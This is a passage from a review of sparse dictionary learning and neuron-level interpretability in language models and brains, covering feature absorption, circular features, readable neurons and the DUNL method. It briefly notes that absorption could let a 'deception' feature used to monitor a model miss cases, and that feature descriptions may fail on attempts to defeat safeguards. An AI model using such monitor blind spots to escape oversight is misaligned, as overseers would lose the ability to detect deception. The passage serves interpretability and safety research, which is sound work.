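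Paulo and Belrose attribute their result to the many local minima of the cost function, which the uniqueness theorems don't rule out. The result weakens the claim that the atoms are unique in practice and complicates comparisons between systems. An earlier study by Balagansky and colleagues had used a public collection of autoencoders to match features across layers of the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from the collection's makers that every autoencoder in it had started from the same random seed, which probably contributed to the matches.

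### Splitting and absorption

Dictionaries of different sizes also contain different features, for reasons that are easier to understand. In Bricken and colleagues' work, a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It is fairly harmless if users know about it, since they may want either the general feature or the specific ones.

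Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 atoms. They inserted atoms from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured how the reconstruction changed. Some atoms improved it, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. For instance, the 1,536-atom dictionary had an atom for "make sure" with no counterpart in the 768-atom dictionary. Other atoms made the reconstruction worse because they repeated what the smaller dictionary already covered.

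Some of the repeated atoms were similar to several atoms in the smaller dictionary at once, as if the larger one had combined them. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular unit vectors. With an atom for each, a blue square needs two weights of 1, and the penalty is 2λ. With a single unit-length atom for "blue square", it needs one weight of √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is perfect either way. If a network represents only three colours and three shapes, a large enough dictionary will therefore tend to learn nine atoms, one for each combination.

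To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues fitted a second dictionary, with only 2,304 atoms, to the 49,152 atoms of a large dictionary. An atom for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of an atom's parts picked the right atom from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the second dictionary explained only about 55% of the variance in the atoms, so the Einstein atom may also contain something specific to Einstein that isn't in the list of parts.

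Absorption is a more harmful result of the same penalty. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that track the first letter of a word in autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words. It was inactive on "short", although the model can spell that word correctly, and a feature specific to "short" was active instead.

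The arithmetic is the same as for the blue square. The word "short" always starts with S, so the autoencoder can use one fewer weight by adding the "starts with S" direction to the atom for "short". The general feature then has to stay inactive on that word, or the reconstruction would include the direction twice. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by switching off the "short" feature, which greatly reduced the model's preference for the right first letter. The effect was no longer significant when they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the atom.

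In a simulation with four known features, absorption appeared only when one feature never occurred without another. It also appeared in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary didn't remove it.

Absorption is more direct evidence against the usefulness of dictionaries than the random controls are. Someone who used a "deception" feature to monitor a model could miss the cases that more specific features had absorbed, and reading the feature's strongest examples wouldn't reveal the omission. No autoencoder feature identified words' first letters as well as a simple classifier trained on labelled words. Leask and colleagues mainly provide evidence against uniqueness. They conclude that no size of dictionary gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they advise researchers to try several sizes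 and keep the one that suits the task.

### Days of the week on a circle

A separate problem is that some features may not be single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar atoms from dictionaries for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and looked at the activity each group reconstructs. In one group for each model, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order. Months did too, as did the years of the 20th century in GPT-2.

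Engels and colleagues call a feature with two or more dimensions irreducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates cannot split it into two parts that are either independent or never occur together. The latitude and longitude of a place may be two independent features. When the days of the week are arranged on a circle, a day's horizontal position constrains its vertical position, so the two are not independent.

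The equation x = Dz can still describe a circle, because sums of directions make up the plane that contains it. But a dictionary can give each day of the week its own atom, with neighbours about 51 degrees apart, so that each day needs only one weight. The sparse code then represents the days as seven separate features and omits the fact that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. The angles between the atoms contain that information, but researchers usually ignore them when they read features one at a time.

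Engels and colleagues also tested whether networks use the circle. They gave models 49 problems such as "two days from Monday" and 144 similar problems about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. The researchers then moved the activity for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activity in that layer to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer with its activity for the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 problems right, so having a circle doesn't mean a network can calculate with it.

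Researchers disagree about whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues noted that the days form seven clusters with nothing between them. But when they added "very early" or "very late" to a day, its position moved towards the previous or the next day, which suggested that the circle might represent time within the day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same movements in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt this interpretation. Clock times moved the activity by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "notably dusty", moved it by similar amounts.

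Gupta and colleagues then shifted the activity halfway towards a neighbouring day and asked the model to complete sentences that end in an hour. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. It changed by one to two hours after a shift of the same size along a direction outside the circle's plane that separates early from late times. The model represents the time of day, but apparently not on the circle.

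Their other tests also favour seven separate states. When they moved the activity steadily around the circle in an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. When a sentence made it less clear which of two days was meant, the activity usually stayed on one day's spoke and moved towards the centre. Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier reported smooth changes in behaviour around the circle, but they had moved the activity in a late layer, close to the output. Gupta and colleagues also got smooth changes there.

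If this is right, sparse dictionaries describe weekdays better than they first seemed to. A dictionary with one atom per day fits the seven spokes, and a smaller weight on one atom represents uncertainty about the day. The code still leaves out the meaningful order of the spokes. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that weekdays are naturally discrete, and leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

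The other dispute is about whether the network uses the circle to calculate. Gupta and colleagues cite 2026 work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama solves problems about cycles with ordinary base-10 addition. So the circle could represent the starting day even if the network doesn't do the arithmetic by rotating around it. Prieto and colleagues also showed in 2026 that correlations in the training data can arrange features in a circle. These findings weaken the case that circles are units of computation. But Engels and colleagues' interventions show that the starting day's position on the circle affects the answer, so a researcher who treats each atom separately may miss how the network uses them together.

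### How dictionary researchers have responded

Many dictionary researchers now concede that a network has no unique dictionary, but argue that dictionaries are still useful. Bricken and colleagues were already agnostic in 2023 about whether networks are really made of features, although they found similar features in different models and took this as a sign that features exist beyond a single network. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a practical way to divide up a network's activity. Peng, Movva and colleagues give another defence in the title of their 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. This division is sensible because someone who already has labelled examples of a concept can train a classifier, while a dictionary can suggest concepts that nobody thought to label. A person can then check each suggestion,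 so it matters less that another random seed would have produced a different list.

Others have tried to fix the method. Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, learn nested dictionaries. Each smaller dictionary has to reconstruct the data on its own, which should discourage general features from being absorbed into specific ones. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, Matryoshka autoencoders recovered a few more of the moderately common features but fewer of the most common ones, and no more in total than two of the other three types of autoencoder. Fel, Lubana and colleagues, including Demba Ba, proposed archetypal autoencoders in the same year to make dictionaries more stable.

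A larger change is to model what a layer does. A transcoder learns to predict the output of part of a network from its input, using a sparse code in between. This addresses the claim about computation more directly. Transcoders could still have some of the same faults. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test them, but suggest running the same random controls on them. By 2026, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, researchers were also splitting the trained weights into components, so that they didn't have to infer the computation from activity alone.

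Evaluation has become stricter. Heap and colleagues want random networks to be a routine baseline, and Korznikov and colleagues offer their partly random autoencoders as a minimum test for any new design. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* grades claims about a feature on six levels, from showing that it is present in the activity to explaining the network's computation. Claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour. Barez and colleagues still list inactive and duplicated features, absorption, and instability across seeds among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. They say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the most serious safety problems.

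## Are individual artificial neurons already readable?

The faults of sparse autoencoders would matter less if researchers could read a network's neurons directly. In 2023 this looked hopeless. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". They scored the neurons of their one-layer transformer from 0 to 14, and the median was 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron. An OpenAI project that automatically generated explanations of neurons found about 1.7% of them interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

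In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata recalls both results and argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and its main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron in this kind of model multiplies two numbers computed from its inputs, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata judges each sign, or pole, separately. In the audit, about 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and Cammarata doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

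### Two famous examples, read again

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers had studied it with feature visualisation, which adjusts an artificial image to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the journalist 高 (2026) explains that this method can mislead because InceptionV1's training photographs include many cats and dogs. Whiskers and fur therefore appeared in the artificial images whether or not they were needed to activate the neuron.

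Cammarata's team used artificial images that activate the neuron more like real photographs do, and also looked for what suppresses it most. They found that the things that activated it, including the pointed faces of foxes and the spray of a fireboat as well as the fronts of cars, shared a V shape, while the things that suppressed it were round.

The other example is a circuit, meaning a group of connected neurons that carry out a task together. In 2020 Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues reported that a car detector in InceptionV1 fed into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing "car" across neurons that mostly detected dogs, so that later neurons could read it back. This circuit introduced the idea of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object squarely faces the camera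 and send their output to separate circuits for cars and for dogs. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit that stores a feature across neurons for something else and later reads it back.

The new readings are plausible, but after seeing two unlike things, one can often find an abstract description that covers both. The foxes and the fireboat are better evidence than the cats and cars because they are new cases that fit the V shape. A stricter test would use photographs of cats in which no V is visible. If the neuron responds to the V shape, it should stay inactive.

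### Growth instead of packing

Many neurons appear to pack unrelated features together. Cammarata's alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect related features during training, then features related to those. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In 高's example from vision, a neuron for the yellow flowers of oilseed rape might extend to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and end up responding to broccoli. Someone who saw it respond only to the flowers and the broccoli would call it polysemantic.

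The two explanations predict different things about which features share a neuron. Under superposition, features can share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so knowing one reveals little about the other. Under recursive generalization, each feature should be a short step from another. The weakness of this account is that a long enough chain of short steps can connect almost anything. Cammarata's best answer is to watch neurons develop during training, because a chain observed as it forms is much harder to dismiss than one reconstructed afterwards.

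Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. Researchers who first studied the network could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but added later architectural changes that help deep layers learn, and 99% to 100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. Small networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons needn't make them respond to arbitrary mixtures of features. It also shows that readability depends on the network's design, so a finding about one architecture may not carry over to another.

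An extreme version of the experiment is a less fair test than the milder changes in layer size. According to 高, Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons were clear but broad, and a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. Superposition is supposed to appear when a layer has too few neurons for its features. But if the original neurons stood for 480 features, the compressed sensing formula k·log(n/k) gives 11 dimensions for just two active features, even before multiplying by its constant. Ten neurons could hardly have kept all 480 features in recoverable form, so the network probably had to merge them.

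### Three tests on a large language model

Cammarata's audit gives an overall impression. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, tests more precise claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides most of its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts.

To test how many neurons matter at once, they first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert activations to zero on each forward pass, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. But the loss is an average, so a small rise could hide serious damage on rare kinds of text.

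Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into modes. A neuron that responds to varied texts therefore counts as doing one thing if it plays the same part in the computation each time. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode with by far the largest effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for "tornado". The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

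Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a language model used it to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since almost anyone could tell a passage about Colorado from a random one, and Heap and colleagues' random networks show that readable features can come from the text alone. A harder test switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult with a wrong description.

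### How much depends on the model and the threshold

The sparsity result holds less strongly in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by a group posting as inneratom-ai, counted the neurons that each of 23 open models had to keep per token when allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning every neuron is available for every token. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%. The share fell with size in all four dense families, but the number of neurons rose, from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token in Gemma 3.

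Even in the model Goodfire studied, the share of neurons kept depends on which neurons are counted and how they are ranked. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is active on every token. Tigges and colleagues left it untouched and kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced this to 12%.

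The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because each neuron gets only tokens the router has already sorted. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with k-means clustering made the neurons look almost as selective. The group hasn't repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

Cammarata acknowledges similar problems with the 90% figure. One neuron in Qwen3-32B responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and the technology of that era. Whether it has one function or several depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. The audit can also make neurons look less readable than they are. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", but the tool missed the connection because it looked only at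 earlier text. Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations are counted, based on small samples that he examined more closely.

Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the score. If a neuron is positive for dogs and negative for cars, it responds to two unrelated things, but both of its poles would pass the audit because each responds to only one. A network made entirely of such neurons would score 100% even though it held twice as many features as neurons, which is a simple kind of superposition.

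The rise from about 2% in 2023 to about 90% in 2026 therefore reflects several changes. The models are newer and the tools are better, but the standard also changed from explaining a neuron's activity to finding one main function per pole, with related secondary functions allowed. The experiments with InceptionV1 suggest that architecture and tools matter a good deal. Applying both the 2023 and 2026 tests to the same neurons would show how much of the rise comes from the new standard, but nobody has done this yet.

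The choice of texts matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters points out that researchers want interpretability mainly for situations nobody anticipated, and asks how accurate the descriptions remain on gibberish, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, and patterns a model has to learn within a single prompt. A description based on ordinary text could be accurate for that text but fail in the cases that matter most for safety.

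### What a neuron adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) study what a neuron contributes to the output, whereas most studies of neurons describe what activates them. In a transformer, each neuron in a wide layer adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Two very different inputs can therefore lead to the same contribution.

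One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the word "John" more likely, both in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automated description of its activity doesn't mention "John", even though it has a single effect on the output.

To interpret the output vectors, they use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each input to a calculation changes each output. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in a text to get a linear map that reads out the concepts in a layer's activations (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Ayonrinde and Lindsey also found that some positions add a lot of noise to the average, and built an improved version that mostly discards them.

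Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If one neuron served both "dog" and "ball", as can happen in superposition, its output vector would probably contain something of each, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted part. The low figure suggests that this is rare, at least for contributions large enough for the lens to detect. But it can't be compared with Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron can have a single output and still respond to many unrelated inputs.

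They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of them. Facts are spread more widely, and making a model get one wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether single neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

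### Replies and contrary evidence

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network and reached a different conclusion about its neurons. It reports extra curve detectors that fill gaps between the angles covered by individual neurons, and some polysemantic neurons that split into simpler features. The extra detectors don't necessarily contradict Cammarata's essay, because a curve at an angle between those of two neurons will activate both, and a large enough dictionary may give that combination its own atom. The split neurons are harder to reconcile with the essay, unless their parts turn out to be related offshoots.

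高 reports that features from sparse autoencoders responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, and suggests that the supposedly disentangled features may be artefacts of the method. That suggestion goes too far, because how broadly a feature responds depends on the size of the dictionary, as feature splitting shows.

Neurons can also be a poor choice in other networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet with the principal components of its activity, and finds that explanations based on neurons are less complete and harder to understand. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so this could be another case of an old architecture whose neurons are hard to interpret, but nobody seems to have retrained it to find out.

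Support for using neurons to study language models also comes from outside Goodfire and Anthropic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as sparse autoencoder features do. This let them trace circuits through the neurons without training a second model.

Other researchers doubt that the results change much. According to a newsroomamerica.com news report (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the essay interesting but not a significant update on the prospects for interpretability. Chris Potts of Stanford described it as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models is currently understood. Hilton's objection is compatible with Cammarata's figures, since knowing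 what most neurons respond to is much less than knowing how millions of them work together. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

### Neurons as the code again

None of these studies compares its neurons with those of a brain, so their implications for the link with neuroscience have to be inferred. If most neurons in a transformer's wide layers are sparse and readable, they resemble the code z in Olshausen and Field's model more than the mixed data x in compressed sensing. One could then compare a simple cell directly with an artificial neuron, without an autoencoder. The language model would also fit the definition of sparsity that Bricken uses, which is about neurons.

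The resemblance is only partial, though. A neuron can be readable without belonging to a sparse population, and the models discussed above needed between 12% and 38% of their available neurons on each token. In the mouse recordings, about 2.5% of neurons responded to an image. These measures are too different to compare precisely, but they give little reason to think the codes are equally sparse. Unlike the neurons in Olshausen and Field's model, those in a transformer's wide layer don't compete to account for an input. Physiologists also identify a sensory neuron by what activates it, whereas Shone and Dunlap's evidence depends on what a neuron adds.

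Even if neurons in the wide layers are readable, the residual stream between those layers could still mix features. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linsefors expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, because compression is needed much more in the stream, and interference would add too much noise if the neurons mixed features too. If so, a transformer would be rather like Isely and colleagues' chain of brain areas, with a sparse code in each area and a mixture in the fibres between them. Dictionary learning would still be useful for the stream, as it would be for recordings from the fibres.

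Even that depends on the stream's activity having the form Dz, and *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that it does. If a direction stands for a feature, adding more of it should give more of the same feature. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when added to the model's activations at four different strengths. Two other vectors each steered a model towards one task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third. Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so they needn't resemble anything the model produces by itself. But they show that a network can respond to a sum of directions in a way you couldn't predict from its response to each direction alone.

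## Dictionary learning applied to recordings from brains

Recordings from brains are noisy, last a limited time and cover a small share of the neurons. Several groups have still fitted dictionaries to them and separated signals that simpler analyses mix together. Most of the firm results so far confirm what physiologists already knew or suspected, so they give some confidence in the method but have added little new knowledge.

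In *Sparse coding and dictionary learning for spike trains to find spatio-temporal patterns*, Tezuka (2015) made an early attempt to use dictionary learning to find sequences of impulses that recur across a group of neurons. Several such patterns can overlap in one recording, and dictionary learning is a natural way to separate them. Tezuka counted impulses in short time bins and fitted a dictionary to the counts, but reported only candidate patterns.

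### Response shapes in time

The most developed method is DUNL (deconvolutional unrolled neural learning), from Ba's group at Harvard and its collaborators. Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals*, which appeared in *Neuron* in March 2025. DUNL treats a neuron's activity during one trial as a sum of short response shapes, called kernels. Each one starts when something happens, such as the delivery of a reward, and its strength can differ from one occasion to the next. The expected activity over time is

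μ = g(a + h₁∗z₁ + … + h_K∗z_K)

Here hₖ is a kernel, and zₖ has one entry per time bin. Each entry gives the strength of the response to an event of type k starting in that bin, or zero if no such event starts there. The star places a copy of the kernel at each nonzero entry, scales it by that entry and adds up the copies. The number a is the neuron's background activity, and g adapts the model to the type of recording, for example by keeping predicted impulse counts positive.

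Apart from a and g, this is x = Dz, where the atoms are copies of each kernel, one for every possible starting time. With three kernels and 100 time bins, there are about 300 atoms for the 100 entries of x, so the dictionary is overcomplete. But these entries are moments in time, whereas in a sparse autoencoder study they are different neurons. DUNL separates signals that overlap in time within one neuron's activity, and this overlap is a different kind of mixing from superposition.

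Like LISTA, DUNL computes the code with an unrolled network, but its encoder reuses the kernels at every step, so the encoder's weights have a direct meaning in the model. DUNL also takes more steps than a sparse autoencoder (20 in one simulation).

### Salience and value in dopamine neurons

Many dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Wolfram Schultz has proposed that their response to a reward has two parts, an early one that signals salience (roughly, how noticeable the event is) and a later one that signals value. Researchers usually average the response over a time window, which can hide the distinction between the two parts.

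Suppose the salience response has the shape (3, 1, 0, 0) over four time bins and the value response has the shape (0, 2, 2, 1). With strengths of 1 and 2, the neuron's activity is (3, 5, 4, 2), which adds up to 14. A pure salience response with a strength of 3.5 also adds up to 14, so the two cases have the same average.

Tolooshams and colleagues applied DUNL to recordings of 40 dopamine neurons in mice. The mice received between 0.1 and 20 microlitres of reward, either without warning or 1.5 seconds after an odour that predicted the reward's timing but not its size. The researchers gave DUNL the times of the odours and rewards but not the amounts. They fitted one kernel for the odour and two for the reward, shared by all the neurons. The strength of the first reward kernel hardly changed with the amount of reward, while that of the second clearly increased.

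The second kernel's strength also tracked the amount of reward better than the average firing rate did in the 600 milliseconds after delivery. The advantage was clear for unexpected rewards (p = 0.00006) but borderline for expected ones (p = 0.050). Leaving out the first 125 to 150 milliseconds made the average more informative, but still less so than the second kernel. Principal component analysis and a regression with response shapes chosen in advance did not produce the same separation. LFADS, a deep network that infers hidden factors behind neural activity, also failed to separate them, as both of its factors contained information about value.

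The researchers chose to use two reward kernels, in line with Schultz's proposal, so the number wasn't a result from DUNL. An exact fit also doesn't determine the two shapes. For example, the activity (3, 5, 4, 2) is also 1·(3, 3, 2, 1) + 1·(0, 2, 2, 1), where the first shape blends salience and value. Very small rewards help distinguish the two pairs of shapes, because they should produce almost only the salience response, (3, 1, 0, 0). The original pair describes this response with one nonzero strength, while the blended pair needs strengths of 1 and −1, so a sparse method should select the original. Tolooshams and colleagues got similar results when they fitted each neuron separately and when they used less than 8% of the data.

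The separation was less clean in a second experiment, which used calcium imaging to record 56 dopamine neurons. The fluorescent signal takes seconds to fade, so the response to the odour was still present when the reward came three seconds later. Many neurons had no obvious salience response. The value component alone was no more informative about reward size than a four-second average, and only the sum of all the reward components did better. Tolooshams and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing the leftover odour response. Removing it is useful for analysing such recordings, but the improvement doesn't independently confirm that the neurons carry two separate reward signals.

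The olfactory cortex offered more chance of learning something new, because its responses to sequences of odour pulses were largely unexplored. The researchers recorded 770 neurons in mice that smelled 50-millisecond pulses at random times, and fitted one kernel per neuron. They then sorted the kernels by shape into four groups. Odour excited the neurons in three groups, with different time courses, and suppressed those in the fourth. The researchers chose the number of groups and got similar results with three or five, so the result doesn't show that exactly four types of neuron exist. *Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice* also used DUNL to fit one kernel per neuron in this area.

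### Finding the events as well

In all of these analyses, the researchers supplied the event times and estimated only the shapes and strengths. When the times are unknown, they must be estimated too, which makes the task full sparse inference.

Tolooshams and colleagues tested DUNL on recordings from the somatosensory thalamus, which relays touch signals to the cortex. In each trial, a device moved one whisker of an anaesthetised rat 16 times, once every 125 milliseconds. The researchers did not give DUNL the times of these movements, but let it infer up to 18 events, shared across all the neurons. DUNL detected the movements more accurately than a standard peak-finding algorithm. The kernel suggested that the neurons respond to the whisker's velocity, as earlier studies had reported.

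DUNL explained 17.7% of the variance with 18 events and 16.1% with 16. A regression that used the true event times and could vary the strength of each response explained 14.7%. DUNL may have done better partly because it could place events wherever impulses happened to cluster.

They also analysed a 90-minute session in which one mouse encountered various objects and events while optical fibres measured dopamine signals in several parts of the striatum, a region that receives input from dopamine neurons. Nobody had recorded when the events occurred. The kernels lasted longer in the ventral striatum than in the dorsal striatum, which again matched earlier experiments. The analysis used only one mouse, so it serves as a demonstration of what DUNL can do with unstructured behaviour.

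Simulations help show how far to trust the inferred times. With two types of event and 25 training trials, DUNL recovered the kernels well. It detected about 80% of events to within 50 milliseconds and 92% to within 75. In another simulation with five true kernels, fits from different starting points agreed best when the researchers set the dictionary size to five. Checking this agreement is a practical way to choose the size, although real data may not have such a clear best number. DUNL can't distinguish two kernels that have similar shapes and always occur together, whatever size is chosen.

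### Patterns across many neurons

Other studies treat a population's response to each image as one data point, as sparse autoencoder studies do. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, asked whether weighted sums of neurons are easier to interpret than single neurons. They found the weights by grouping similar patterns of activity with k-means. To measure how interpretable a neuron or weighted sum was, they took the nine images that activated it most. They then used an automatic measure of similarity to guess which of two further images also activated it strongly. The guess should be easier if the neuron or weighted sum responds to one kind of thing.

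One data set came from 449 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques viewing 1,379 pictures of faces and objects. The other came from 159 neurons in a face-selective area, recorded with 2,100 pictures of faces. The weighted sums scored higher than single neurons in both data sets. Some of the sums responded to faces, and others to keyboard keys, round objects or written characters. The result for the 159 neurons is surprising because an earlier analysis of the same neurons had emphasised how well individual cells match separate features of faces.

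Klindt and colleagues suggest that the brain may use superposition, which would explain the result, but so would noise. If ten neurons all respond to faces, each with its own random variation, their average will pick out faces more reliably than any one of them, even without superposition. K-means also has an advantage because it groups images that produce similar activity, and such images often look alike. Weighted sums were easier to interpret than single units even in untrained image networks, which have no learned features to recover. In a trained network, k-means also did better than the sparse autoencoder they tried.

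*BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025) fitted sparse autoencoders directly to human brain scans. Eight people had each viewed about 10,000 photographs during functional MRI, which measures activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. The researchers fitted autoencoders and three older methods to each visual region. They looked for components that responded most strongly to images sharing one of about 1,300 concepts, such as "open mouth". The table shows how many concepts matched at least one component with a score above 0.5, averaged over the eight people.

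| Components | Measured responses only | With predicted responses added |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 104 | 219 |
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
| Principal components | 20 | 78 |
| Non-negative matrix factorization | 19 | 61 |
| Independent components | 11 | 207 |

The sparse autoencoders did best in both columns. Their many components give them many chances to match a concept by luck, but the voxels, at about 40,000 per person, also had many chances and matched fewer than half as many concepts. The threshold is fairly generous. Because the score can double for rare concepts, a component can pass even if little more than a quarter of its strongest images show the concept.

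The second column depends on another model's predictions of how each person's brain would respond to about 120,000 more photographs. With independent component analysis, the number of concepts rose from 11 to 207, so the predictions must be much easier to decompose than real scans. Some of the extra structure may come from the model that made the predictions. Wasserman and colleagues also checked their explanations against measured responses.

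Many of the patterns match the known roles of brain regions, such as faces in the fusiform face area. Others are more specific, including separate patterns for surfing, soccer and tennis in a region that responds to bodies. The concepts found in a region overlapped by 67% to 84% between pairs of people, but this was significantly more than chance in only two of nine regions. For concepts found in all eight people, the overlap was 35% to 61% and significant in six regions. Wasserman and colleagues say confirming the new patterns will require targeted experiments.

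Software for this kind of analysis is becoming easier to use. In *A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery*, Pouget, Bhagat and Molas-Medina describe NLDisco, a package that fits sparse encoder-decoder models to neural recordings. It recovered the known features of an artificial data set, a necessary first check.

### Features of a model of the recordings

Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, applied a sparse autoencoder to POYO+, a transformer trained on calcium imaging of the visual cortex in 256 mice to predict what a mouse was seeing and how fast it was running. The autoencoder took the vector of 64 numbers just before the transformer's output and represented it with 192 units. In the version that reconstructed the vector best, 20 units were active at a time.

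POYO+ identified the direction of a moving striped pattern, out of eight possible directions, about 45% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Passing the vector through the autoencoder lowered this accuracy by only about five percentage points. The new units were also more selective. The median new unit responded to 40% of the combinations of direction and frequency, compared with 90% for the median original unit.

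Switching off the units tuned to one direction mainly impaired predictions for that direction. Switching off units associated with SST cells, a type of inhibitory neuron, lowered accuracy in identifying those cells from 73% to 56% but did not significantly affect accuracy for VIP cells, another inhibitory type. The remaining accuracy came partly from units that mixed information about both types.

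These experiments show what POYO+ uses to make its predictions, which isn't necessarily what a mouse's brain uses. POYO+ learned to predict the direction of the pattern, so one would expect units for direction just before its output as long as the recordings contain that information in some form. Freeman and colleagues also measured selectivity using the directions POYO+ predicted instead of the ones the mouse saw. A different model trained on the same recordings might have different units.

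Units associated with VIP cells had stronger negative links to particular directions than units associated with SST cells. This fits known differences between the cells, even though POYO+ had not learned to identify either type. Checking such a result still requires examining the neurons themselves.

### From a useful tool to a claim about brains

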